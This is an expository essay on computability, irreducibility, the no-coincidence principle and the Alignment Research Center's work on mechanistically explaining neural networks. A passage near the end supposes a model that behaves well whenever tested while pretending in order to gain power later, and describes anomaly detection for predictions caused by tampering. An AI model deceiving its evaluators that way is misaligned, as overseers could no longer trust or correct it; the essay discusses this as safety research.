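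The undecidability of the halting problem also limits what we can prove about particular machines. Suppose a mathematical theory proves only true statements, and a program can list its axioms. If the theory could prove of every machine that never stops that it never stops, we could solve the halting problem by running any given machine while listing the theory's proofs, until either the machine stopped or we found a proof that it never stops. Since we can't solve the halting problem, every such theory must fail to prove this for some machines that never stop.

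For any theory, some Game of Life patterns never die out although the theory can't prove it. Mathematicians may be able to prove it in a stronger theory, because "unprovable" here always means unprovable from certain axioms. This makes the patterns poor examples of behaviour without an explanation.

### Chaitin's Omega

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin argued that some facts are out of reach in a deeper way. We choose a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, and write a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit. Omega is the probability that this program eventually stops:

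Ω = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that stop

If the only programs that stopped were 0 and 110, for example, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary.

Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Omega could solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits. They would run every program in parallel and add 2^(−length) to a total whenever one halted. Once the total reached the number given by those n digits, no other program of up to n bits could halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Omega. Chaitin used this to show that the first n digits have no description much shorter than n bits.

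He also proved that a theory with K bits of axioms can settle at most about K digits of Omega. If a theory could settle many more than K of the first digits, a short program could search through its proofs and print those digits. The program and the axioms together would then describe the digits in fewer bits than is possible.

Chaitin concluded that almost all the digits of Omega are "true for no reason". He takes a reason to be something simpler from which a fact follows, and these digits don't follow from anything simpler than themselves. This challenges Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason.

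A defender of Leibniz could reply that each digit does have a reason of a kind, since it follows from which programs stop and which don't. A program that stops has a complete trace of the steps that led it to stop. Chaitin's theorem shows that a long stretch of digits has no short reason, but the defender never promised a short one. However, the working test requires explanations to be short, so this reply doesn't support the universal claim.

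Logicians including Torkel Franzén and Panu Raatikainen have criticised Chaitin's broader conclusions. The number of bits in a theory's axioms is a poor measure of what it can prove, because we can add a long but useless axiom to any theory. The number of digits a theory can determine also depends on the choice of programming language. Cristian Calude and colleagues calculated the first 64 digits for one language in 2002. Robert Solovay had already constructed another for which the standard axioms of set theory can't determine even one digit, assuming that the axioms are sound. Chaitin's main point still holds, because any one theory can determine only finitely many digits in any language.

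Omega provides a counterexample to the universal claim. In principle, someone could build a Game of Life pattern that runs every program and displays the running total in binary. Each digit would eventually settle on the corresponding digit of Omega, although there would be no general way to tell when it had. Any explanation from which we could work out the first billion settled digits would have to be roughly a billion bits long or longer.

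Even so, we would understand what the display adds up, why its digits settle and why we can't predict them. It also shows Omega only because someone built it to do so, so it gives us no reason to expect anything similar in a cell or a trained network.

### Computational irreducibility and Rule 30

Stephen Wolfram makes a much broader claim. He ran many simple automata in the 1980s and came to suspect that many of them are computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can replace running them.

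Wolfram's argument relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. The brains and computers we use to make predictions are systems of this kind, so they have no general advantage over the system they are trying to predict, and usually can't compute its behaviour faster than the system itself produces it.

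Parts of this have a proof and parts do not:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some computations have no much faster substitute | Theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) |
| Rule 110 can carry out any computation | Theorem (Cook, 2004) |
| Almost all systems that aren't obviously simple are equally powerful computers | Conjecture |
| Rule 30 is computationally irreducible | Conjecture |
| The middle column of Rule 30 looks random for its first billion steps | Observation |

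Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that Rule 110 can simulate Turing machines fairly efficiently. Together with the 1965 theorem, this implies that no method can always predict Rule 110 with exponentially less work than running it. Smaller shortcuts could still exist, as could large ones for particular starting rows. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of no other elementary rule that had been proved irreducible.

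The evidence that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible is that nobody has found a shortcut. Wolfram himself treated the matter as open in 2019, when he offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about its middle column. He asked whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth digit always takes work at least proportional to n.

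We can still prove things about Rule 30. Its rule is

new value = left XOR (centre OR right)

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Rearranging this gives

left = new value XOR (centre OR right)

If we know the full history of two neighbouring columns, we can work out the column to their left, then the next one, and so on.

We can prove some facts about all later steps of Rule 30 without running it. For example, if it starts from a single 1, two neighbouring columns can't both end up repeating. Suppose they did, from step T and with a common period of p steps. Then every column further left would also repeat from step T with period p. But the pattern spreads left by exactly one cell per step, so a column far enough to the left contains only 0s until long after step T + p. If that column repeated, it would have to contain 0s forever, yet the edge of the pattern eventually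 reaches it and puts a 1 there. This argument is a version of one that Erica Jen published in the 1980s.

### Coarse-graining irreducible automata

Rule 30 suggests that we may be able to understand some features of a system even if we can't predict every cell. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such features in all 256 elementary automata. They coarse-grained each automaton by giving each block of cells a single label, much as Simon gave each room a single temperature. They then checked whether the labels follow a rule of their own.

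Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, use Rule 146 as an example. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. The result looks random. We can coarse-grain it as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of three cells.
2. Label a block 1 if it contains 111, and 0 if it contains anything else.
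3. Run Rule 146 for three steps and label the blocks again.
4. Check whether each new label depends only on the old labels of the block and its two neighbours.

Under this rule, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start. The labels therefore follow Rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if all three cells above it were 1.

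Rule 128 is easy to predict, because every run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step. We know without simulating anything that if Rule 146 starts with 101 consecutive three-cell blocks of 1s between blocks of other kinds, one of those blocks will still be 111 after 150 steps, and none will be after 153.

The drawback is that one label now covers seven of the eight possible blocks. If we replace one of these seven with another, the labels stay the same, even though the change can spread through the detailed pattern without limit. The labels also soon carry little information if each cell starts as 0 or 1 at random, because almost all of them become 0. After ten steps, the chance that a given block is 111 is 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. Rule 128 correctly predicts that almost every label is 0, but the detailed pattern still looks as random as before.

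Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. They suspected that they lacked the computing power to find coarse-grainings for these. Rule 154 is fairly regular by Wolfram's own classification, so failing to find a coarse-graining for a rule does not show that the rule is irreducible.

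Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later used a faster method to search for coarse-grainings into other elementary rules, using blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones but none for the 16 exceptions. They also point out that nobody has a way to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so Rule 30 may have one that no search has found.

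The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the coarse-grainings are trivial. For example, under Rule 110, no row can produce the sequence 01010 in the next, so it can occur only in the first row. If we label each block of five cells 1 when it contains 01010 and 0 otherwise, every label is 0 after the first row. This is a valid coarse-graining of a system that can carry out any computation, but we learn almost nothing from it about what the system does. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney use a measure of shared information to test how coarse-grainings relate to the structures that people notice.

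Israeli and Goldenfeld also studied a better example, an automaton with 14 possible values per cell that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to imitate any other automaton. Its designers left some entries in its rule table free. If those entries keep a cell's value the same, we can coarse-grain the automaton into one with four possible values per cell, in which no cell ever changes. This version leaves out most of the activity but correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure. So we can understand some of the behavior of a system that is undecidable in full detail.

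### How noise can make long-run statistics computable

Some exact systems, unlike the logistic map at r = 4, have averages that we cannot predict. Moore's maps have long-run averages that no algorithm can calculate, and *Dynamics and abstract computability* (2009) reports a computable dynamical system for which no algorithm can compute any of the steady long-run distributions.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied systems with a little added noise. At each step, the state follows the rule and then jumps to a random point within a small distance ε. They proved that if the system is confined to a bounded region, then for almost every ε above zero, an algorithm can compute all the basic long-run distributions as precisely as we like.

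We can see roughly why from Moore's particle, which stores distant parts of the tape in the later binary digits of its position. Random jumps of about 2⁻³⁰ scramble the digits beyond about the 30th. The particle can then reliably store only a limited amount of information, so it has only finitely many states that we can tell apart.

When a system moves at random between a few states, its long-run statistics are simple to calculate. Suppose that it moves from state L to state R with probability 10% at each step, and from R to L with probability 30%. In the long run, it must move equally often in each direction, so

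0.1 × (share of time in L) = 0.3 × (share of time in R)

It therefore spends 75% of its time in L and 25% in R. A realistic system needs many more states, but the idea is similar.

Braverman and colleagues conjecture that noise removes all uncomputable behaviour from systems described by finitely many numbers. Ordinary computers work reliably despite noise, but a computer with unlimited memory would need unlimited parts. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends the result for long-run statistics to some systems described by infinitely many numbers.

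Noise lets us calculate the averages but makes the path of a single particle harder to predict. When the noise is small, the calculation can take a great deal of computation, because each extra bit of reliable memory doubles the number of states. And an algorithm that produces the right percentages may not help anyone understand why they are right.

### Which explanations irreducibility rules out

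If a system is computationally irreducible, no explanation can predict every detail of its future with less work than simulation. An explanation that had to provide every detail would therefore fail the working test, which requires it to take less work than simulation. But people rarely ask for every detail, and irreducibility doesn't prevent them from understanding particular features, as we did for Rules 30 and 146.

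People can also sometimes design patterns with the features they want. In February 2025, enthusiasts surrounded the R-pentomino, which behaves erratically on its own, with other patterns that repeatedly restore it, so that the whole arrangement repeats every 80 steps. Wolfram calls the predictable parts of such systems "islands of reducibility".

But we can't choose the features freely. Most ways of labelling blocks don't produce labels with a rule of their own, and nobody in these searches found any that do for Rule 30. The features that interest us may be among those with no shortcut.

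Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, argues from his own experiments that trained networks rely on irreducible computation, so we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what they do. A single pass through an ordinary network takes a fixed number of steps, so undecidability doesn't prevent us from explaining it, though irreducibility still could. But even if some of a network's computation is irreducible, the behaviour that matters to people may have a simple explanation, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

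## Whether every regularity has a reason

Most digits of Chaitin's Omega have no reason simpler than themselves, but none is surprising, because each is just 0 or 1, as if decided by a coin toss. It would be far stranger if every millionth digit were 0 for no reason. Many mathematicians doubt that striking patterns ever occur by luck alone. If they are right, we can expect any regularity that would be very unlikely by chance to have an explanation.

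The mathematician Timothy Gowers holds that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason, which he calls the no-coincidence principle. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman explains that Gowers wanted to know why mathematicians confidently believe statements they can't prove. One such statement is that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11% of the first million digits instead of about 10%, the excess would be more than 30 times the typical random fluctuation. Something about π would have to cause it, and mathematicians see no sign of such a cause.

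The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that tries to make AI systems safe by finding mathematical explanations of their behaviour. Its researchers believe a stronger version of the principle, in which the reason is also not much longer than the fact it explains. This version would apply to trained neural networks because they are mathematical objects.

The principle doesn't cover ordinary coincidences. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that if it takes ten bits to specify a possibility, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and we shouldn't look for reasons for those ten.

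### Predicting the number of twin primes

A heuristic argument gives us reason to expect that a statement is true without proving it. In such arguments, we typically treat quantities as independent until we find a link between them. Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two (such as 11 and 13), are a good example.

About one in every ln n numbers near n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding these probabilities for all n below one million gives about 6,250 pairs. There are actually 8,169, so the estimate is almost a quarter too low.

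The estimate is too low because n and n + 2 are linked. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which makes it more likely that neither is divisible by 2. On the other hand, only one n in three has neither n nor n + 2 divisible by 3. We can correct for each prime in turn:

| Prime | Chance that it divides neither of two independent numbers | Chance that it divides neither n nor n + 2 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
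| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 0.97 |

The corrections for larger primes are even closer to 1, and the product of all the corrections is about 1.32. This raises the prediction to 8,248, which is 1% too high. The remaining difference of 79 is about what we would expect from chance, so it doesn't need a separate reason.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this argument in 1923. The predicted number of pairs grows without limit as we include larger numbers, so mathematicians expect infinitely many twin primes. The argument is not a proof, but it does well on the working test because it is short, takes far less work than listing the primes, and lets us answer what-if questions. For example, the correction for 3 is 1.5 instead of 0.75 for pairs that differ by six, so the argument predicts about twice as many of them as twin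 primes, which matches the actual counts.

A heuristic argument can also fail because we have missed a link. Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Below one million, 39,322 primes leave remainder 3 and only 39,175 leave remainder 1, though we might expect the two kinds to be equally common. Primes with remainder 3 are ahead at most other stopping points too. Neyman mentions this as an apparent coincidence that turned out to be real and to have a reason. The total that tends to come out even includes squares of primes, each counted as half a prime. The square of an odd prime always has remainder 1, so primes with remainder 1 are slightly scarcer. Mathematicians have to assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis to prove that the bias exists, but they understand why it should.

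### A coincidence that turned out to have a partial reason

The number e^π − π is about 19.9991, and for decades people cited its closeness to 20 as pure coincidence. Only about one random number in 550 is as close to a whole number. Hilton reckons this isn't surprising enough to need a reason, because there are many hundreds of equally short combinations of e and π, and one or two of them should come this close by luck.

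Nevertheless, in 2023 A. Doman found a partial reason in the theta function, which the mathematician Carl Jacobi studied in the nineteenth century:

θ(x) = 1 + 2e^(−πx) + 2e^(−4πx) + 2e^(−9πx) + …

This function has the symmetry θ(1/x) = √x θ(x). Differentiating both sides and setting x = 1 gives θ′(1) = −θ(1)/4. If we write this out as a series and collect the terms, we get

(8π − 2)e^(−π) + (32π − 2)e^(−4π) + (72π − 2)e^(−9π) + … = 1

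The first term is 0.9997, so the others add very little, and e^π is about 8π − 2. Subtracting π leaves 7π − 2. Since π is close to 22/7, this is close to 22 − 2 = 20.

The theta function explains why e^π − π is within about 0.01 of 20, but part of the closeness still seems to be luck. The value of 7π − 2 is about 19.9911, which is 0.0089 below 20, and the terms we ignored add back 0.0080. We know of no reason why these two small errors nearly cancel, though a one-in-ten coincidence hardly needs one. Still, the example shows why we shouldn't call something a brute fact merely because nobody has found a reason for it.

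### Antihydra

We can apply the same reasoning to a dynamical system. Antihydra is a process that enthusiasts found in 2024 while studying Turing machines with only six states. It starts with n = 8 and a counter at 0, and repeats these steps:

1. If n is even, add 2 to the counter. If n is odd, subtract 1.
2. If the counter is below 0, halt.
3. Replace n by 3n/2, rounded down.

It begins like this:

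| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 | 454 |
| Counter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

As of 2025, nobody had proved whether Antihydra ever halts. For a heuristic argument, suppose that n is even or odd at random, with equal probability. Let p be the chance that the counter ever falls to one below its present value. Half the time, this happens at the next step. The other half of the time, the counter rises by 2, and it then has to fall by one three times, which has probability p³. So

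p = ½ + ½p³

One solution is p = 1, but the counter rises by ½ per step on average, so the correct solution is the smaller one, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. To halt from a counter of b, the process must fall by one b + 1 times, so

chance of ever halting = 0.618^(b+1)

At the start, the chance that Antihydra ever halts is 62%, so an early halt would not have been surprising. After ten steps the counter is 11 and the chance is about 0.3%. Enthusiasts have run the process for more than two billion steps, and the counter was above one billion by then. The chance of halting after that is less than one in 10^(200,000,000).

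The assumption of randomness has some support. If we ignore the halting rule and run the process for t steps from each of 2ᵗ consecutive starting numbers, every possible sequence of t evens and odds occurs exactly once. So the assumption is exactly right for a randomly chosen starting number, and the heuristic step is to assume that 8 is typical.

If Antihydra never halts, that needs no special reason, because we would expect it of a counter that rises on average. If even numbers added only 1 to the counter, the same calculation would give p = 1, and we would expect the process to halt eventually. But if Antihydra itself halted now, after reaching a counter of a billion, we would expect to find a reason, such as a hidden tendency for n to become odd. We could prove that it halted from a complete trace of the run without learning what the tendency was.

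Antihydra therefore isn't a good counterexample to the universal claim. Even if no proof exists that it runs forever, we already have a short account of why it should. But we can explain why the counter went from 11 to 10 at step 8, rather than up to 13, only by working out that 135 is odd.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

No one can prove or refute Gowers's principle because its terms "outrageous coincidence" and "reason" are too vague. Neyman proposed a precise version for reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates whose input we can always recover from their output.

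Take a reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit's outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, the chance is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. So a circuit with property P almost certainly has some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones.

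Neyman's computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is an algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π (which has nothing to do with the number) and accepts or rejects them, such that:

- V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.
- For every circuit C with property P, there is some π that V accepts, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C.
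- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The advice serves as the explanation because it describes the structure that gives the circuit its property, but it need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part now matter, so the chance of property P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V may accept such a circuit because of this structure, even if P is false for it.

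The conjecture has to allow V some mistakes. If it required V to be right about every circuit, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that whenever no input to a circuit has some easily checked property, there is a short proof that none does.

There are many circuits, but too few for us to expect even one to have property P purely by luck. For n = 30, we can describe any circuit of the kind Neyman suggests, with 900 layers of gates, in under a million bits, so there are fewer than 2^(1,000,000) of them. The chance that a random function has P is about one in 2^(1,500,000,000). But this argument is itself heuristic, and Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out luck completely.

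The evidence so far is limited. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small reversible circuits with property P using one particular method, the structure responsible for P was obvious. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. Refuting one of those stronger forms would therefore count against the weak form too.

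Circuits with random gates are still very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for networks with random weights that could replace these circuits in the conjecture. The conjecture is interesting only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise the "outrageous" property might be common. Their independence depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input. One of the most popular is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

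Dunbar and Aaronson give a formula for how the correlation between two inputs changes with depth in a very wide network. If the inputs start uncorrelated, a ReLU network raises their correlation to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation approaches zero with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over normally distributed inputs is zero. ReLU meets this condition if we subtract its average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. For networks whose activation function meets the condition, they suggest using the property that no input in some set produces an all-negative output.

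Dunbar and Aaronson think that a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour produces detectable structure, and therefore that interpretability is feasible. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. This seems right, but "detectable" here means detectable by an algorithm. The advice it receives can be as long as the circuit or longer, and a person may not be able to understand it.

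### The Hadamard conjecture

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of order 4:

```
+  +  +  +
+  −  +  −
+  +  −  −
+  −  −  +
```

The order of any Hadamard matrix larger than 2 by 2 must be a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture is that such a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. As of 2025, the smallest order for which nobody had found one was 668.

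David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to early 2025, calls this a worrying potential counterexample to ARC's version of the no-coincidence principle. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. He says this more or less commits ARC to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

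A rough count shows where the difficulty comes from. There are 2^(n²) ways to fill in a grid of order n. Two random rows agree in exactly half their positions with probability about √(2/(πn)), and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, we would expect about five Hadamard matrices of order 12, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁹. For order 668, the same calculation gives less than one chance in 2^(600,000) that even one exists.

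The obvious heuristic argument therefore predicts that large Hadamard matrices don't exist, but many do. We can turn any Hadamard matrix H into one of twice the order by putting copies of H in three quadrants of a larger grid and H with its signs reversed in the fourth. This is a good reason for matrices to exist at the orders it covers, but it doesn't cover 668, because it would need a Hadamard matrix of order 334, which can't exist because 334 isn't a multiple of 4.

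We can do better by looking only at matrices with a certain structure. J. M. Goethals and J. J. Seidel showed how to build a matrix of order 668 from four sequences of 167 signs, as long as the sequences satisfy 83 conditions. There are 2⁶⁶⁸ choices of sequences, and each condition holds with probability about 6%, or roughly 2⁻⁴. If the conditions are independent, about 2³³⁵ choices should work. This is a respectable heuristic argument that a matrix of order 668 exists. But the conditions become harder to meet as the order grows, and the same calculation predicts that no choices work above an order of about 170,000.

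A complete argument would have to point to a further structure that works for every multiple of 4. If the Hadamard conjecture is true and no short reason for it exists, ARC's principle is false. But the failure to find a reason so far doesn't prove that there is none. Matolcsi also doubts that two proven results, the Basel problem and Jacobi's four-square theorem, have explanations as simple as their statements. He concedes that this is hard to judge without a formal definition of simplicity.

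### Finding gliders with two sensors

ARC hopes to use the reason for a regularity to work out what is happening inside a system. Its researchers illustrated this with the Game of Life. They imagined scientists who don't know the rule and can't see the grid, but have two sensors, A and B, each of which detects whether a single cell is live. B is 25 cells from A along a diagonal.

Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01% of them, which is 100 times as often. The scientists train a model to predict the readings. Suppose that the model happens to work by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of cells live, and running the Game of Life for 1,000 steps. The scientists then look for a heuristic argument that explains the link between the sensors:

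1. They treat every cell as independent. A cell is then live at the next step with probability 4.8%. They can repeat the calculation for later steps, but since the cells are independent, it never predicts a link between A and B.
2. They look for a chain of events that would link the sensors. A glider may form near A, pass over it and travel towards B. It moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so if nothing gets in the way, it arrives 100 steps later. Adding this to the argument raises the predicted rate to 0.004%, which is much closer to the real one.
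3. To decide whether a glider caused a particular pair of readings, they check whether those events took place in the model on that occasion. If not, the readings had some other cause.

A computer could in principle do all of this without anyone understanding what a glider is. ARC would like to do the same with a model that predicts what a camera will record. If people normally appear on camera because they are there, an automatic check could detect when the model predicts that they will appear for a different reason, such as someone tampering with the camera.

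The method can be too strict. If a glider gun forms and fires gliders over both sensors, it may report an anomaly, because the explanation involved gliders that formed at random at the start. ARC's researchers suggested ways to separate the glider from its origin but weren't sure these would work.

The scientists in the story also need to find the argument. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, its founder, Paul Christiano, argues that finding one may be no harder than training the model. If an explanation never needs more parameters than the model it explains, a random search for the explanation would take no longer than a random search for the model. Ordinary training improves a model in small steps, so we might also improve the explanation this way, alongside the model.

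Gliders are a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. Christiano notes that we can write down the Game of Life in about 200 bits, while some correlation in it might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. He answers that a pattern can produce a noticeable correlation only if it forms fairly often, which requires the model to simulate enough random cells. Anyone who used as much computation to search for the pattern as the model uses for the simulation should find it too. This answer works for patterns that arise by chance, but he has no proof that it works in general, and says only that he hasn't found a clear counterexample.

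### "Barack" and "Obama"

Matolcsi is much more sceptical and gives ARC's full plan almost no chance of success. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the three posts he published in 2025 about the obstacles facing ARC.

His main objection is that some of what a network does has no reason inside the network. The language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The reason lies in American history. Nothing in the model's weights explains why Barack Obama has that surname, so within the network it is a brute fact about the training text.

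Once we allow some brute facts, we need to decide which ones. A model that behaves well whenever someone tests it could be honest, or could be pretending in order to gain power later. If we accept its good behavior in tests as another brute fact about the training data, we haven't explained the behavior and might miss any deception.

Looking for an explanation of everything would also be a mistake. Matolcsi imagined a model that had learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but as two separate facts. A search that rewarded better explanations might spend all its time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and fail to reach anything dangerous. He knew of no way to direct the search to the facts that matter.

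A 2026 reply to his post is evidently by Christiano, since its author mentions having just returned to ARC, as Christiano did that August. He agrees that ARC had no clear answer in 2025 but says that it now does. He claims that everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation, and that brute facts come only from outside data. ARC had once been prepared to accept the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Christiano now thinks that researchers should be able to calculate how much less often a chess program wins against a given opponent after losing its queen, and that the calculation should be more accurate than an estimate from a set of games.

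He would keep the remaining brute facts as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up few of a network's parameters. But "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be strange to assume it about the data.

This is an improvement because it draws the line in a principled place and gives us a test. A network that learns chess only by playing against itself has no outside data, so according to Christiano all its behaviour should have an explanation. If ARC can't explain such a network, it can't attribute the failure to the data. But the reply doesn't help much yet with language models, which learn almost everything from human-written text. ARC would still have to separate what a model learned about the world from what it does with that knowledge, and Christiano says this isn't currently its main focus.

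### Estimating a network's output without running it

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had a more concrete goal. The usual way to find out how a network behaves on average is to run it on many random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that analysing how the network works can always do at least as well. ARC researchers call such an analysis mechanistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unchecked behaviour is like the behaviour one has checked.

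His example is the average of a function λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where λ is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that λ is +1 for 530 and −1 for 470. The sampling estimate of the average is 60/1,000, or 0.06. For a mechanistic estimate, we assume that the unchecked numbers average zero and are independent of those we checked, which gives 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of zero, and the mechanistic estimate is far better. If λ doesn't behave this way, the no-coincidence principle implies there is a reason, which we could add to the estimate.

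ARC has shown that this can work for neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose layers each multiply their input by a table of weights and then apply an activation function. The inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. If a single ReLU neuron receives such an input with mean 0 and variance 1, we can calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 1,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.02.

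For a whole network, Wu and colleagues summarize each layer's activity by its averages, the correlations between neurons, and higher-order corrections that measure how far the activity is from a normal distribution. They calculate each layer's summary from the previous layer's, without running the network on any input. They proved that for networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of about the network's width, provided the accuracy target is demanding enough.

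They also tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The new method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. When there is only enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour might be too rare to turn up in a test.

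These results support the idea that an average over a complicated computation can have a shortcut, but the networks were untrained. Treating most quantities as independent works in a random network because nothing has made them depend on each other. Training creates dependencies, and Wu and colleagues say that their method would not work well throughout training. They suggest splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part but leave this to future work. Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which one has to identify structure and add it to an estimate.

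*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) separates ARC's two bets. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of this kind. This is again the argument from the track record of science, with the same weakness that people tend to study problems they can solve. He gives less than even odds to the other bet, that finding the explanations for neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

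Neither bet is about human understanding. Neyman writes that ARC isn't looking for explanations people can understand, because it doesn't think it can safely assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. Computers would use the explanations to estimate risks and detect anomalies. For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes for an explanation that also has roughly a trillion parameters. Finding one would be strong evidence that the network's behaviour has a reason, but a person reading one parameter per second would need more than 30,000 years to read it all.

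## Explanations that are too long to grasp or too hard to find

An explanation with a trillion parameters, like the one Christiano hopes for, could exist and still be useless to a human reader. Some behaviour has no explanation shorter than a complete record of it. The simplest examples are sequences of coin flips.

### Tables with no pattern

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

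K(x) = min { length of p : program p prints x and stops }

A string of a million 0s has very low complexity. So do the first million binary digits of π, which look random but which a short program can calculate. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings. Any Python program can be run in Java by putting a Python interpreter written in Java in front of it, so switching from Python to Java raises the complexity K(x) of a string x by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever x is.

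Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there aren't enough short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but the number of programs with at most n − 20 bits is no more than

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2¹⁹, or 524,288, can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If we toss a coin a million times and write down the results, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits will print them.

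We usually can't be completely certain about a particular string, because no algorithm can calculate K. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above a million. This program would need only the algorithm and the number one million, so it would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. (If the algorithm is itself very long, we can use a larger number.)

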